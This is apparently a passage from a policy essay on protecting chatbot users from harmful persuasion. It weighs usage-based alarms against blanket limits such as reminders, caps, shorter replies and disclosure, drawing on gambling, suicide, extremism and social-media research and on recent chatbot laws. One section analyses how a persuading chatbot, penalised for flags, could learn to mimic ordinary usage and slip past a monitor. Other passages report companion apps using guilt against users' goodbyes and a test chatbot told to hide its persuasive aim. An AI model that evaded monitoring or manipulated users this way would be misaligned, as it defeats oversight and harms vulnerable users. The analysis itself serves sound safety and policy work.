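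Auer and Griffiths tested whether such records match what gamblers say about themselves. They analysed 945 customers of a European online casino who had filled in a standard nine-question screen for problem gambling. About 26% scored as problem gamblers, but the group was self-selected, having found the questions in the site's responsible gambling section. The researchers then trained models to predict the answers from the previous 30 days of play.

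The better model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.729, which means it had about a 73% chance of giving a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher score than a randomly chosen other player. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The test used only a fifth of the players, so the figure is fairly rough.

An alarm that counted days of play would have rated the problem gamblers as lower risk, because they played on an average of 5.8 of the 30 days, compared with 8.3 for the others. They also deposited less money in total, but they lost about €68 on each day they played, while the others gained about €4. Auer and Griffiths think the problem gamblers played less often because they were trying to stop, since 46% of them had taken a formal break from the site during the month, compared with 12% of the others. Someone worried about a companion chatbot might likewise delete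 the app for a week, and the drop in recorded use would look like an improvement.

However, a later study of 1,611 customers of a North American gambling site found that session length was among the strongest predictors of self-reported problem gambling (Auer and Griffiths, 2026, *Using Machine‑Learning Algorithms to Predict Self‑Reported Problem Gambling*). The others included the number of deposits per session and the amount bet per day.

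In *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025) linked the accounts of 1,470 Australian customers to a survey and trained several models to flag those at high risk. The models found 65% to 76% of the high-risk customers and correctly cleared 71% to 84% of the rest. Between 33% and 50% of the flags were right. Using six months of records instead of 30 days made little difference. Adding two survey questions, about how satisfied customers were with their gambling and how many betting accounts they had, raised the AUC from 0.752 to 0.850.

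These models come close to the accuracy gamblers want. Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asked Canadian online gamblers how accurate a detection system should be before anyone uses it. Their answers implied a sensitivity of at least 74% and a specificity of at least 69%. That standard seems sensible for a fairly common problem, but for a harm that affects 0.15% of users, it would allow about 306,000 false flags per million users to find 1,100 people.

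Some gambling models don't rely on the amounts of money involved. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* used data from several companies and countries and reported that its models still worked reasonably well when applied to another country. The useful signs included frequent deposits within a session, several payment methods and earlier use of tools such as spending limits. A chatbot's log has little that resembles these, because a subscriber pays the same amount each month whether the chatbot is helping or harming them.

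A chatbot alarm would probably do worse than a gambling alarm, mainly because nobody records lost trust as it happens. Lost money is a large part of the harm in gambling, and the company records all of it. *Online Gambling Detection Systems* (Ajhari, Aji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even in gambling, patterns change over time and models become less reliable unless somebody updates them. Chatbots change faster than games like roulette, so an alarm trained on last year's users might need constant retraining.

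### Can a phone detect suicidal thoughts?

Phones and smartwatches can record sleep, movement and heart rate without recording speech. *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* covers research up to June 2024 and includes eleven studies that tried to predict suicidal thoughts or behaviour from such data. Predictions from sensor data were generally less accurate than predictions from people's answers to questions. Four studies tested whether adding sensor data to those answers improved predictions, and three found that it didn't. The review also found serious weaknesses in the studies' methods, so the evidence is weak both for and against sensors.

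*Ecological Momentary Assessments and Passive Sensing* reports on young adults after a visit to an emergency department. They answered short questionnaires on their phones about how they were feeling, and devices recorded their heart rate, activity and sleep. The questionnaires predicted the next day's suicidal thoughts with an AUC of 0.84. The sensor data predicted them poorly, and adding it to the questionnaires didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

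The selected models didn't include sleep, whether measured by a sensor or reported by the person. This is discouraging for an alarm that treats chatting at 3 a.m. as a sign of lost sleep and lost sleep as a sign of suicidal thoughts. However, these young adults were probably already at higher risk than most people, and poor sleep may have been too common among them to distinguish one from another. The study also didn't test location or patterns of communication, so contact with other people could still prove useful.

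### What medical records add

Models that predict suicide from medical records use diagnoses, prescriptions and past hospital visits, which provide much more information than a usage log. Some also analyse the content of doctors' free-text notes.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and study type. Sensitivity was highest in studies that compared known cases of self-harm with a chosen comparison group, a design that tends to exaggerate accuracy. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

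The likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, so the 8 in the example above is about what researchers achieve with full medical records. Spittal and colleagues show that the value of such a model depends heavily on whom it screens. Among people who have just left hospital after harming themselves, 16% do so again within a year, so about 66% of flags from a model with a likelihood ratio of 10 would be right. In the general population, about 0.01% of people die by suicide each year, so with the same likelihood ratio one flag in a thousand would be right. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than older questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening.

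Some reviews give much more encouraging figures. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, a review of 104 studies that also covers suicidal thoughts, reports an average positive predictive value of 41% across the 46 studies that reported it, with a range of 2% to 100%. Much of that spread probably reflects who was in each study. A model with the review's average sensitivity (68%) and specificity (81%) would reach a positive predictive value of 41% only if about one person in six had the outcome.

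### Finding extremist accounts from their activity

An older Twitter study, *Predicting online extremism, content adopters, and interaction reciprocity* (Ferrara, Wang and colleagues, 2016), seems at first to show that an alarm can do very well without reading much. It took 25,538 accounts that Twitter had suspended in the first half of 2015 for supporting Islamic State and compared them with 25,000 randomly chosen followers of such accounts. Its models used 52 features, such as how often an account tweeted, how long it waited between tweets and how many followers its retweeters had.

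The better model caught 89% of the extremist accounts, and 86% of its flags were right. Its AUC was 0.87. When the researchers trained it on the first five months and tested it on the sixth, the AUC was 0.93.

The method still relied on the content of the tweets in two ways. First, the average number of hashtags was one of the three most useful features, and counting hashtags requires having the text, but not understanding it. Second, people had read the tweets to compile the list of extremist accounts. Volunteers who knew Arabic reported the accounts, and Twitter's staff checked the reports. The later YouTube research depended on a similar list.

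The 86% also depends on the study's design, because half of the accounts in the sample were extremist. On Twitter as a whole, where extremist accounts are much rarer, nearly all of the flags might have been wrong.

A bigger limitation for our purposes is that these accounts were already spreading propaganda. Ferrara and colleagues also tried to predict which ordinary followers would retweet material from an extremist account, which is a little closer to detecting persuasion. The AUC fell to 0.77, or 0.80 at best when the model used earlier months to predict later ones. It was only 0.72 for predicting which followers would reply to an extremist who contacted them. A retweet or reply doesn't prove that someone has changed their mind, and changes of mind that leave no public trace would presumably be harder to predict.

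### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

The largest system of this kind may be the one that decides whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. These signals seem to require almost no message content, but OpenAI's help page for users, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the "general topics you talk about", so something has to process the messages.

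OpenAI hasn't given an error rate in either document. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, adult subscribers stuck in the teenage version, but doesn't estimate how many there are.

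Age is much easier to detect than manipulation. If ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, then one in eight was a minor, and an alarm with a likelihood ratio of only 8 would be right about slightly more than half of the users it flagged. Teenagers also share a timetable, with school on weekdays and long holidays, while people misled by a chatbot don't. And OpenAI can check some of its predictions, because some users prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. A company that flagged Tom for losing trust in his friends would have no similar way to check.

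### The same accuracy with a rarer harm

These studies' figures look very different when a harm affects only 0.15% of people, so the last column below applies each likelihood ratio to that base rate.

| Study | Prediction | Information about content or money | Likelihood ratio | Right flags in the study | Right flags at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heirene and colleagues | Problem gambling | Bets and deposits | 4.8 at best | 33–50% | 0.7% at best |
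| Spittal and colleagues, studies that followed patients | Self-harm treated in hospital | Medical records, sometimes with notes | 9.4 | 17% | 1.4% |
| *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* | Suicidal thoughts and behaviour | Survey answers and official records | About 3.6 | 41% | 0.5% |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Extremist accounts | Counts of hashtags and links | About 6 | 86% | 0.9% |

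This comparison is crude, since a model's likelihood ratio can change when the model is used on a different population. But it's probably generous to a chatbot alarm, because each of these systems had information that a log of session times lacks. Even so, none came close to a likelihood ratio of 666.

### When is a poor alarm still worth having?

An alarm may still be useful even if 98.8% of its flags are false, provided that responding to a flag takes few resources and does no harm. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a low positive predictive value isn't enough reason to reject a model, because the right standard depends on what happens after a flag.

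In an economic analysis of American primary care, helping patients make a safety plan and then phoning them was worth the cost even if only 0.8% of flags for suicide attempts were right, or 0.07% of flags for suicide deaths. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%. Judged by the thresholds for attempts, the example alarm, whose flags are right 1.2% of the time, would justify the safety plan and phone calls but not the therapy. This comparison is loose, since showing signs of suicidal planning in a chat isn't the same as attempting suicide.

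At ten minutes each, phone calls to follow up all 101,050 flags would still take about 16,800 hours of staff time, or 14 hours for each person who really had the harm. A health service might reasonably pay for that. Showing a helpline number on the screen would cost almost nothing, but people who see such messages constantly tend to dismiss them. Seyedsalehi and Fazel mention a similar "alarm fatigue" among clinicians.

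Locking people's accounts would be much worse. It would cut off 99,850 people without good reason, including some who use the chatbot because they can't afford a therapist. With radicalization, the flag alone could do damage, because a company's list of suspected extremists might leak or a government might demand it.

British gambling rules are meant to match the response to the strength of the evidence. The Gambling Commission says companies must start with milder action when the signs of harm are weak and do more if it doesn't work. When the signs are strong, companies must act automatically, but they must also review each case by hand and let the customer contest the decision. Mistakes in OpenAI's age prediction are simpler to fix. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version loses access to some material until they prove their age, so most mistakes are annoying but brief.

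Spittal and colleagues are more sceptical about sorting people into high and low risk. Intensive help mostly goes to people who don't need it, while most of the people who later harm themselves are in the low-risk group and don't receive it. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm, and offering all of them treatments known to work.

The same argument applies to the helpline message. If it's harmless enough to show to 101,050 people, it's probably harmless enough to show to the whole million, including the 300 whom the alarm missed. So an alarm is most useful for responses that are too expensive or irritating to give everyone, but mild enough to give to a group of mostly unaffected people. A phone call from a trained volunteer might qualify. It's hard to think of an equivalent for Dev's vote, because a call from a technology company asking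 whether he was sure about his choice of party would itself be disturbing.

Accurate predictions do not necessarily help people. When Seyedsalehi and Fazel were writing, they knew of no trial that had tested how using a suicide prediction model affects patients.

### A persuader that adapts

So far we have assumed that the persuader doesn't adapt to the alarm. A malicious developer might design a persuader to avoid being flagged, but this could also happen without malice. If a company penalized its chatbot during training for every flagged conversation, the chatbot might become less harmful, or it might only learn to avoid triggering the alarm.

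There is a mathematical limit on how well any alarm can do as harmful usage comes to resemble ordinary usage, and it depends on the total variation distance between the two. Any group of possible usage records, such as all chats longer than an hour, contains some share of all harmful usage and some share of all ordinary usage. The total variation distance is the largest difference between those two shares that any choice of group can give. It is 0 if the two kinds of usage have identical patterns and 1 if they never overlap.

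For example, suppose 60% of ordinary chats are short, 30% are medium and 10% are long, while 30% of harmful chats are short, 30% are medium and 40% are long. The largest difference comes from long chats, which make up 40% of harmful chats and 10% of ordinary ones, so the distance is 0.3.

Any alarm, however sophisticated, amounts to a choice of which records to flag. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful usage in the flagged group, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary usage there. The gap between them can't exceed the total variation distance. Since the miss rate is 1 minus the sensitivity, it follows that:

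false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

At a distance of 0.3, the two error rates must add up to at least 70%. An alarm with 5% false alarms must therefore miss at least 65% of harmful cases, so it catches at most 35%, and the real figure may be lower. In the example with short, medium and long chats, the best alarm limited to 5% false alarms would flag half of the long chats at random and catch 20% of all harmful chats. The alarm with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would need a distance of at least 0.7.

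Even when the distance is small, most of an alarm's flags can be right if it catches few people. At a distance of 0.3 and a base rate of 0.15%, half the flags could in principle be right if the alarm caught no more than about 30% of cases. Such an alarm might go off only for something as extreme as Chail's 200 messages a day. But a persuader that adapts would avoid the most distinctive patterns first, because those are the easiest to flag.

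If a persuader matched ordinary usage perfectly, the distance would be 0 and the alarm would flag harmful and ordinary cases at the same rate. With a 5% false alarm rate, it would catch 5% of harmful cases. A guardian could do as well by picking users at random. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the records.

The guardian can collect more kinds of record. Adding a signal never reduces the total variation distance, and it may increase it if the persuader has matched session lengths but not, say, how often the user rings their friends. A larger distance allows a more accurate alarm, but collecting the extra records requires much more surveillance, which weakens one of the main reasons for not reading the conversation.

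The persuader also doesn't control everything in the log. It can end a conversation at a reasonable hour, but a distressed user may open the app again at 3 a.m. If the harm changes someone's behaviour, some difference may remain in the log however carefully the persuader behaves. A spiral into paranoia might leave a trace like this, though a changed vote probably wouldn't.

### Does staying within ordinary use protect anyone?

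A persuader that keeps usage ordinary to avoid the alarm gets only an ordinary amount of contact with the user. It can't keep someone talking for six hours a night if six hours would set off the alarm. The alarm might therefore protect people even if it never flagged anyone, just as a speed camera can slow down drivers who never get a ticket.

How useful such an alarm would be depends on the harm. It would help with lost sleep and lost evenings, and it might slow the growth of attachment or paranoia.

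But some ordinary users spend a lot of time with chatbots. Suppose that all 1,500 people with the harm were among the heaviest 1% of a million users. An alarm that flagged that whole 1% would catch all of them, but 8,500 of its 10,000 flags would be wrong. A guardian that found this unacceptable would have to raise the threshold. The persuader could then spend as much time with its users as the heaviest harmless users spend with their chatbots, and some of those people work with a chatbot open all day.

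Short chats are a more basic problem, because a conversation of five to fifteen minutes can change an opinion and a persuader can fit one into almost any pattern of ordinary use. Restricting contact in this way would not help Dev, because a chatbot changed his vote in twelve minutes. It would help Tom only if turning him against his friends took many more conversations than the one he had.

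## Do limits on everyone's use reduce the harm?

A limit on everyone's use doesn't depend on a warning system to pick 1,500 people out of a million. But it may not change how people use a chatbot, or it may change their use without reducing the harm. Few studies have tested either possibility with chatbots, so most of the useful evidence comes from video games, social media and suicide prevention.

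### Four kinds of limit

A reminder interrupts the user with a message, for example that they have been chatting for two hours or that the chatbot isn't a person. The user then decides what to do, so a reminder mainly helps people who had lost track of time or forgotten something. A time cap ends the conversation even if the user wants to continue. A limit on the speed or length of replies lets people chat for as long as they like but reduces how much argument the persuader can fit into each minute. A barrier at the final act makes one dangerous or irreversible step slower or harder, as a hold on large bank transfers does, without changing the conversation.

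The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the classic argument for treating a whole population in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). Many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Suppose 990,000 light users of a chatbot each have a 0.1% chance of coming to harm, and 10,000 heavy users each have a 5% chance. Then 990 light users and 500 heavy users would be harmed. Halving everyone's risk would prevent 745 cases, compared with 500 if an alarm identified every heavy user and all of them were protected.

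Rose's argument gives little support to a two-hour cap, because the cap would legally apply to everyone but restrict only heavy users. Someone who chats for twelve minutes would never reach it. Shorter replies, by contrast, would affect every conversation.

### What the laws require

Sixteen American states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission. New York passed the first. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to tell every user, in speech or writing, that they aren't communicating with a human, but it doesn't require any mention of taking a break. The operator must give this notice at the start of a conversation, though this opening notice is required only once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues.

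The reminder required by California's law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), does mention a break, but it protects fewer people. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over several conversations, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

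China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, teaching tools and customer service bots that don't offer such interaction. Article 18 sets two duties, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. A provider that notices signs of excessive dependence must remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally visible, that AI generated what they are reading. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must also remind users to watch the time. This second reminder is a blanket limit because it applies whether or not the provider has noticed signs of dependence.

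*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the article differently, with providers owing the two-hour reminder only to users who show signs of dependence. The translation has no such condition, and Just Security, an online law journal, also describes a mandatory reminder after two hours of use for users of any age.

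Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026 that take effect in January 2027. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* describes hourly reminders for minors in Washington. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Washington doesn't require a prompt to take a break but forbids operators to discourage breaks, while Oregon has the same three-hour break prompt as California.

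| Law | Who gets the reminder | Interval | What it must tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Section 1702 | All users of AI companions | At the start, then at least every three hours | They aren't communicating with a human |
| California, SB 243 as passed in 2025 | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot isn't human |
| China, Article 18 | All users of the services covered | Every two hours of continuous use | Watch the time |
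| Oregon, SB 1546 | Minors | At least every three hours | Take a break |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Minors | Every hour | The chatbot isn't human |

These intervals are long compared with the conversations that change people's minds. Dev could fit fifteen of his twelve-minute chats into the three hours before New York's second notice. A teenager who spends four hours a day with a companion chatbot might get only one reminder a day under SB 243, and none if those hours are split into several shorter sessions. The law doesn't define how long a pause ends a "continuing" interaction.

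On 10 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that goes further by imposing time limits on minors, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). OpenAI supported the law, SB 1119, which is named after Adam Raine. The law also amends the section of SB 243 that contains the three-hour reminder, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

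*SB 1119* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) analyses the version of the bill that legislators considered in July. By default, a child could spend at most one hour on a single conversation and two hours a day in total, and only a parent could change these limits. The chatbot also wouldn't keep a memory of earlier conversations unless a parent agreed, and the operator would have to delete them within 48 hours. The memory limit could matter as much as the time limits, because a chatbot with no record of yesterday's complaint about a friend can't build on it today unless the child repeats it.

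China requires a mode for minors that offers time limits, and it bans virtual partners and relatives for minors. Limits like these apply to every child, but a service first has to identify which users are children. For example, a cap on minors' use wouldn't apply to those whom ChatGPT's age prediction mistakes for adults.

### What companies have tried

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, a pop-up asks whether it's a good time for a break, and the user can press a button to keep chatting. OpenAI didn't announce a fixed interval, and there seem to be no public figures on how many people stop.

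Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, went much further that October, announcing that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use the site to make videos and stories. The company was facing lawsuits from families, including one over a 14-year-old's suicide.

Microsoft limited chats with its Bing chatbot in 2023 for a different reason, having concluded that very long ones could confuse the model. Soon after its launch, the chatbot sometimes became hostile or declared its love for the user in long conversations. It told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. On 17 February, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one answer. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic and the chatbot lost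 the earlier conversation. Microsoft raised the session limit to six turns within days and to 30 by that summer.

Microsoft's cap limited the persuader's behaviour more than the user's time. It would have prevented the conversations of several hundred turns that worry psychiatrists, at least in their original form. But voters in the American election experiment changed their preferences after only three rounds, so even the strictest version of the cap would have allowed the whole conversation.

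### Do reminders change anything?

The best figure for the effect of a time prompt comes from TikTok, which in 2023 introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, who could enter a passcode to continue. In the company's tests, average use fell by about a minute and a half, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that became public through a Kentucky lawsuit and that NPR reported in October 2024.

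Some reminders may still be useful. An average can hide a few teenagers who put the phone down and went to bed, and TikTok had little reason to make the prompt persuasive. But a chatbot company has much the same incentives, and its chatbot can also try to talk users out of leaving. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), found that popular companion apps responded to about two in five goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. A polite pop-up would have to compete with those tactics. California's July draft would have barred chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks, and Article 19 of the Chinese rules forbids providers from obstructing anyone who wants to leave.

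Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human is based on a different theory, that they become attached because they forget what they're talking to. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo disputed this in a February 2026 opinion paper. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument. People in relationships with chatbots generally know that the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway. Many confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer. Reminding them that it's a machine could therefore make them more attached.

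A reminder that a chatbot isn't human could also make someone lonelier if they feel that only the chatbot understands them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They think the risk depends on the subject of the conversation, and want research on when a service should pause the reminders. But to wait for a calmer moment, a service would have to analyze the conversation, so the safer reminders would no longer be independent of what users say.

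Their paper argues from earlier research on attachment and doesn't test the notices that New York or California requires, so neither the possible harm nor the benefit of those notices is proven. JCOTS finds little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, and describes the legislative remedies as untested. It still recommends a break reminder every two hours for all users, because it thinks waiting for better evidence was a mistake with social media. That seems reasonable, since a break reminder is easy to add and fairly harmless, but the case for repeatedly telling lonely people that their companion is an AI is weaker.

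### Do time caps reduce use?

China has used compulsory time limits the longest. In 2019 it restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and banned play at night. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined the 2019 rule using records of more than seven billion hours of play. After the rule took effect, an account was 14% more likely to show heavy play in a given week. The records didn't include players' ages, so heavier play by adults could have hidden a fall among children. The study also doesn't cover the much stricter 2021 rule.

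The game company Tencent reported that, after that rule, minors accounted for 0.7% of the time people spent on its Chinese games in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. But this counts only the accounts that Tencent knew belonged to minors, so a boy who played on his grandmother's account would be counted as an adult. Some of the fall was probably real, since borrowing an account takes effort, but we can't tell how much from company records.

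People seem more willing to keep to limits they set themselves. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, gave a random group of American smartphone users a tool for limiting their own time on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. Their use fell by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although nobody paid them to use the tool. That is a far better result than TikTok's, and a voluntary tool doesn't burden anyone who is happy with their habits. It won't help someone who thinks the chatbot is the only one telling them the truth, because that person doesn't want to cut down.

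### What happens to people who stop?

A cap that people obey could still fail to reduce the harm. Researchers have tested this with social media by paying people to leave, which is a much larger change than a two-hour limit.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues offered Facebook users money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it watching television alone and some with friends and family. They also used other social media less. They became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations. Their views on political issues became less polarized, but they knew less about the news and disliked the other party about as much as before.

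A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found less political change. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to stay off the platform for either six weeks or one. The longer absence had almost no effect on polarization, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. Staying off Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but the estimate didn't meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

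The experiment most relevant to somebody in Tom's position took place in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), asked people to leave Facebook during the week in July when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups afterward than those who stayed. The effect seemed worse for people with few neighbours from other groups, apparently because Facebook had been one of their few points of contact with them.

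The benefit of a cap depends on what replaces the chatbot. If Tom spends the free evening with the friends he has begun to doubt, he may find that they are decent people after all, but if he spends it alone, going over what the chatbot told him, a cap may do very little. Social media differs from a private conversation with a chatbot, since most of what people read there comes from other people. No comparable experiment has paid heavy users of companion chatbots to stop.

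### The costs of cutting people off

A cap on use can cut someone off during a crisis. Suppose a teenager has used up her two hours by 11 p.m. and then starts telling the chatbot she wants to hurt herself. If the cap holds, she loses whatever support it was giving her. If the service makes an exception for crises, it has to read her messages to recognize one, and other users will soon learn what to type to get more time. A fixed closing message with a helpline number doesn't require reading messages or give anyone extra time, but it's a poor substitute for a reply to what she said.

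Laws that rely on time limits also impose duties that depend on what a user has written. SB 243 requires operators to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. China's Article 13 requires a provider that finds a user in clear danger to intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

Abrupt removal can itself cause distress. In February 2023 Replika stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play, and many users felt that their partner had become someone else. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, reports signs of mourning and worse mental health in users' posts. A daily cap is gentler because the companion is available again the next day, but people attached enough to need a cap are presumably also the ones who would miss the companion most.

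A cap on everyone's use also restricts people whose heavy use is harmless. A novelist, a programmer and a blind person who uses a chatbot to describe their surroundings may all pass two hours before lunch. The Chinese rules address this by excluding services without continuing emotional interaction, and the California laws by exempting tools used only for work. But people use general-purpose assistants for both work and companionship. JCOTS argues that it makes no sense to distinguish companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship. This is a sensible view of the risk, but it makes a cap harder to write.

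Some people will move to another service. A limit of two hours per app allows six hours across three apps, and a model that runs on the user's own computer has no operator to enforce a limit. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, people who left didn't move to other social media in large numbers, which is mildly reassuring, but they had volunteered and were being paid. People who resent a limit may choose the service with the fewest protections, and would then also lose access to crisis referrals.

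### Slower and shorter replies

Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI was less persuasive when its replies were short and delayed. There is no direct evidence this good for reminders or caps, which also don't affect short conversations like the ones in the study.

A regulator could enforce such a rule without reading any conversations, by setting a maximum number of words per reply and a minimum wait. But the rule would slow down good arguments as much as bad ones. A chatbot that is talking someone out of a conspiracy theory also needs room for evidence. Few people would tolerate a 90-second wait for a pasta recipe, so a company would want to exempt ordinary questions, and it would have to identify the topic to do so. Short replies may also do nothing to reduce attachment, since a message as short as "I missed you today" can encourage it.

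### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion, and whether also disclosing the chatbot's purpose would help. Disclosure resembles a blanket limit because everyone receives it and nobody has to judge the chatbot's arguments, though it doesn't restrict use.

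In one experiment, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. A control group saw no notice. A second group saw a card before the chat, and a banner throughout it, stating that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including its assigned position and the order to conceal its aim. The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen.

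Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by only 6.3 with the instructions on display. The label probably failed because participants already knew they had talked to an AI, as 98% or 99% did in every group. Nearly 30% of the control group even falsely remembered seeing a label. These results suggest that New York's notice would do little to protect people against persuasion, though they don't show whether it helps with loneliness.

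People who knew the chatbot's purpose argued back more and found it more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages and spent longer chatting than the control group, so session length would again have been misleading. The estimated protection held for all 60 issues, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had chosen issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive.

The experiment didn't test the parts of the disclosure separately. Learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim would make most people suspicious, so a campaign without that instruction might lose less influence. People may also stop noticing a card they see every day. The disclosure also doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. A health service that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination would have to show the same kind of card, and might lose half its effect too.

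The larger weakness is that disclosure relies on the operator to tell the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making disclosures binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the published instructions with the ones the chatbot receives, without taking a position on immigration or tax. But a company could train a political preference into the model and leave the instructions blank, and a fraudster would ignore the rule.

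Often there is no persuasive intent to disclose. The chatbot that agrees with Tom about his friends may have no instructions about friendship, only a general tendency to agree. Its operator could truthfully say that it isn't trying to persuade anyone.

### Barriers that leave the thoughts alone

The strongest evidence for any blanket limit comes from suicide prevention and doesn't involve conversation. Means restriction makes common methods of suicide harder for everyone to access, for example by putting up barriers at places where many people have died, so nobody has to identify who is at risk.

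Limits on everyone's use work partly because the most dangerous period can be very short. Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 people who had been referred to a hospital after a suicide attempt (*The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, 2009). Nearly half reported that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of that attempt and making it. An obstacle that delays somebody by an hour may therefore outlast the impulse.

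When barriers go up at a suicide hotspot, some people go elsewhere, but far too few to cancel the benefit. *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis and colleagues, 2013) combined studies of barriers at several sites. Deaths fell by 86% at the protected sites and rose by 44% at others nearby. Deaths by the same means across the cities studied still fell by 28%.

Sri Lanka banned a series of highly toxic pesticides in the 1980s and 1990s. Gunnell and colleagues estimated in *The impact of pesticide regulations on suicide in Sri Lanka* (2007) that about 19,800 fewer people died by suicide from 1996 to 2005 than in the previous decade. Other things changed in those years, but the falls in suicide coincided with the bans. Hospital admissions for self-harm with pesticides didn't fall in the same way; people went on harming themselves, but more of them survived.

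For the same reason, means restriction does little about self-harm ideation. A barrier doesn't make anyone less unhappy, and it won't interrupt a chatbot that encourages despair. It gives people a chance to live long enough for treatment, friends or time to help. Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) followed 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide at one American site. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, often decades later.

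Waiting periods for gun purchases are a similar barrier to violence. As with suicide, the barrier can prevent the act but doesn't change the belief behind it. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, estimated that American laws delaying gun purchases by a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Political attacks are too rare to measure the effect on them separately, and someone who plans an attack for months can wait out a week's delay.

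### Which limit suits which harm?

These judgements are rough, since only the limits on replies and the disclosure of intent have direct experimental support with chatbots.

| Limit | Radicalization | Changed votes | Self-harm ideation | Lost trust in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Probably little effect | Almost none | May protect sleep; a not-human notice may hurt isolated users | Little, unless they prompt the user to see friends |
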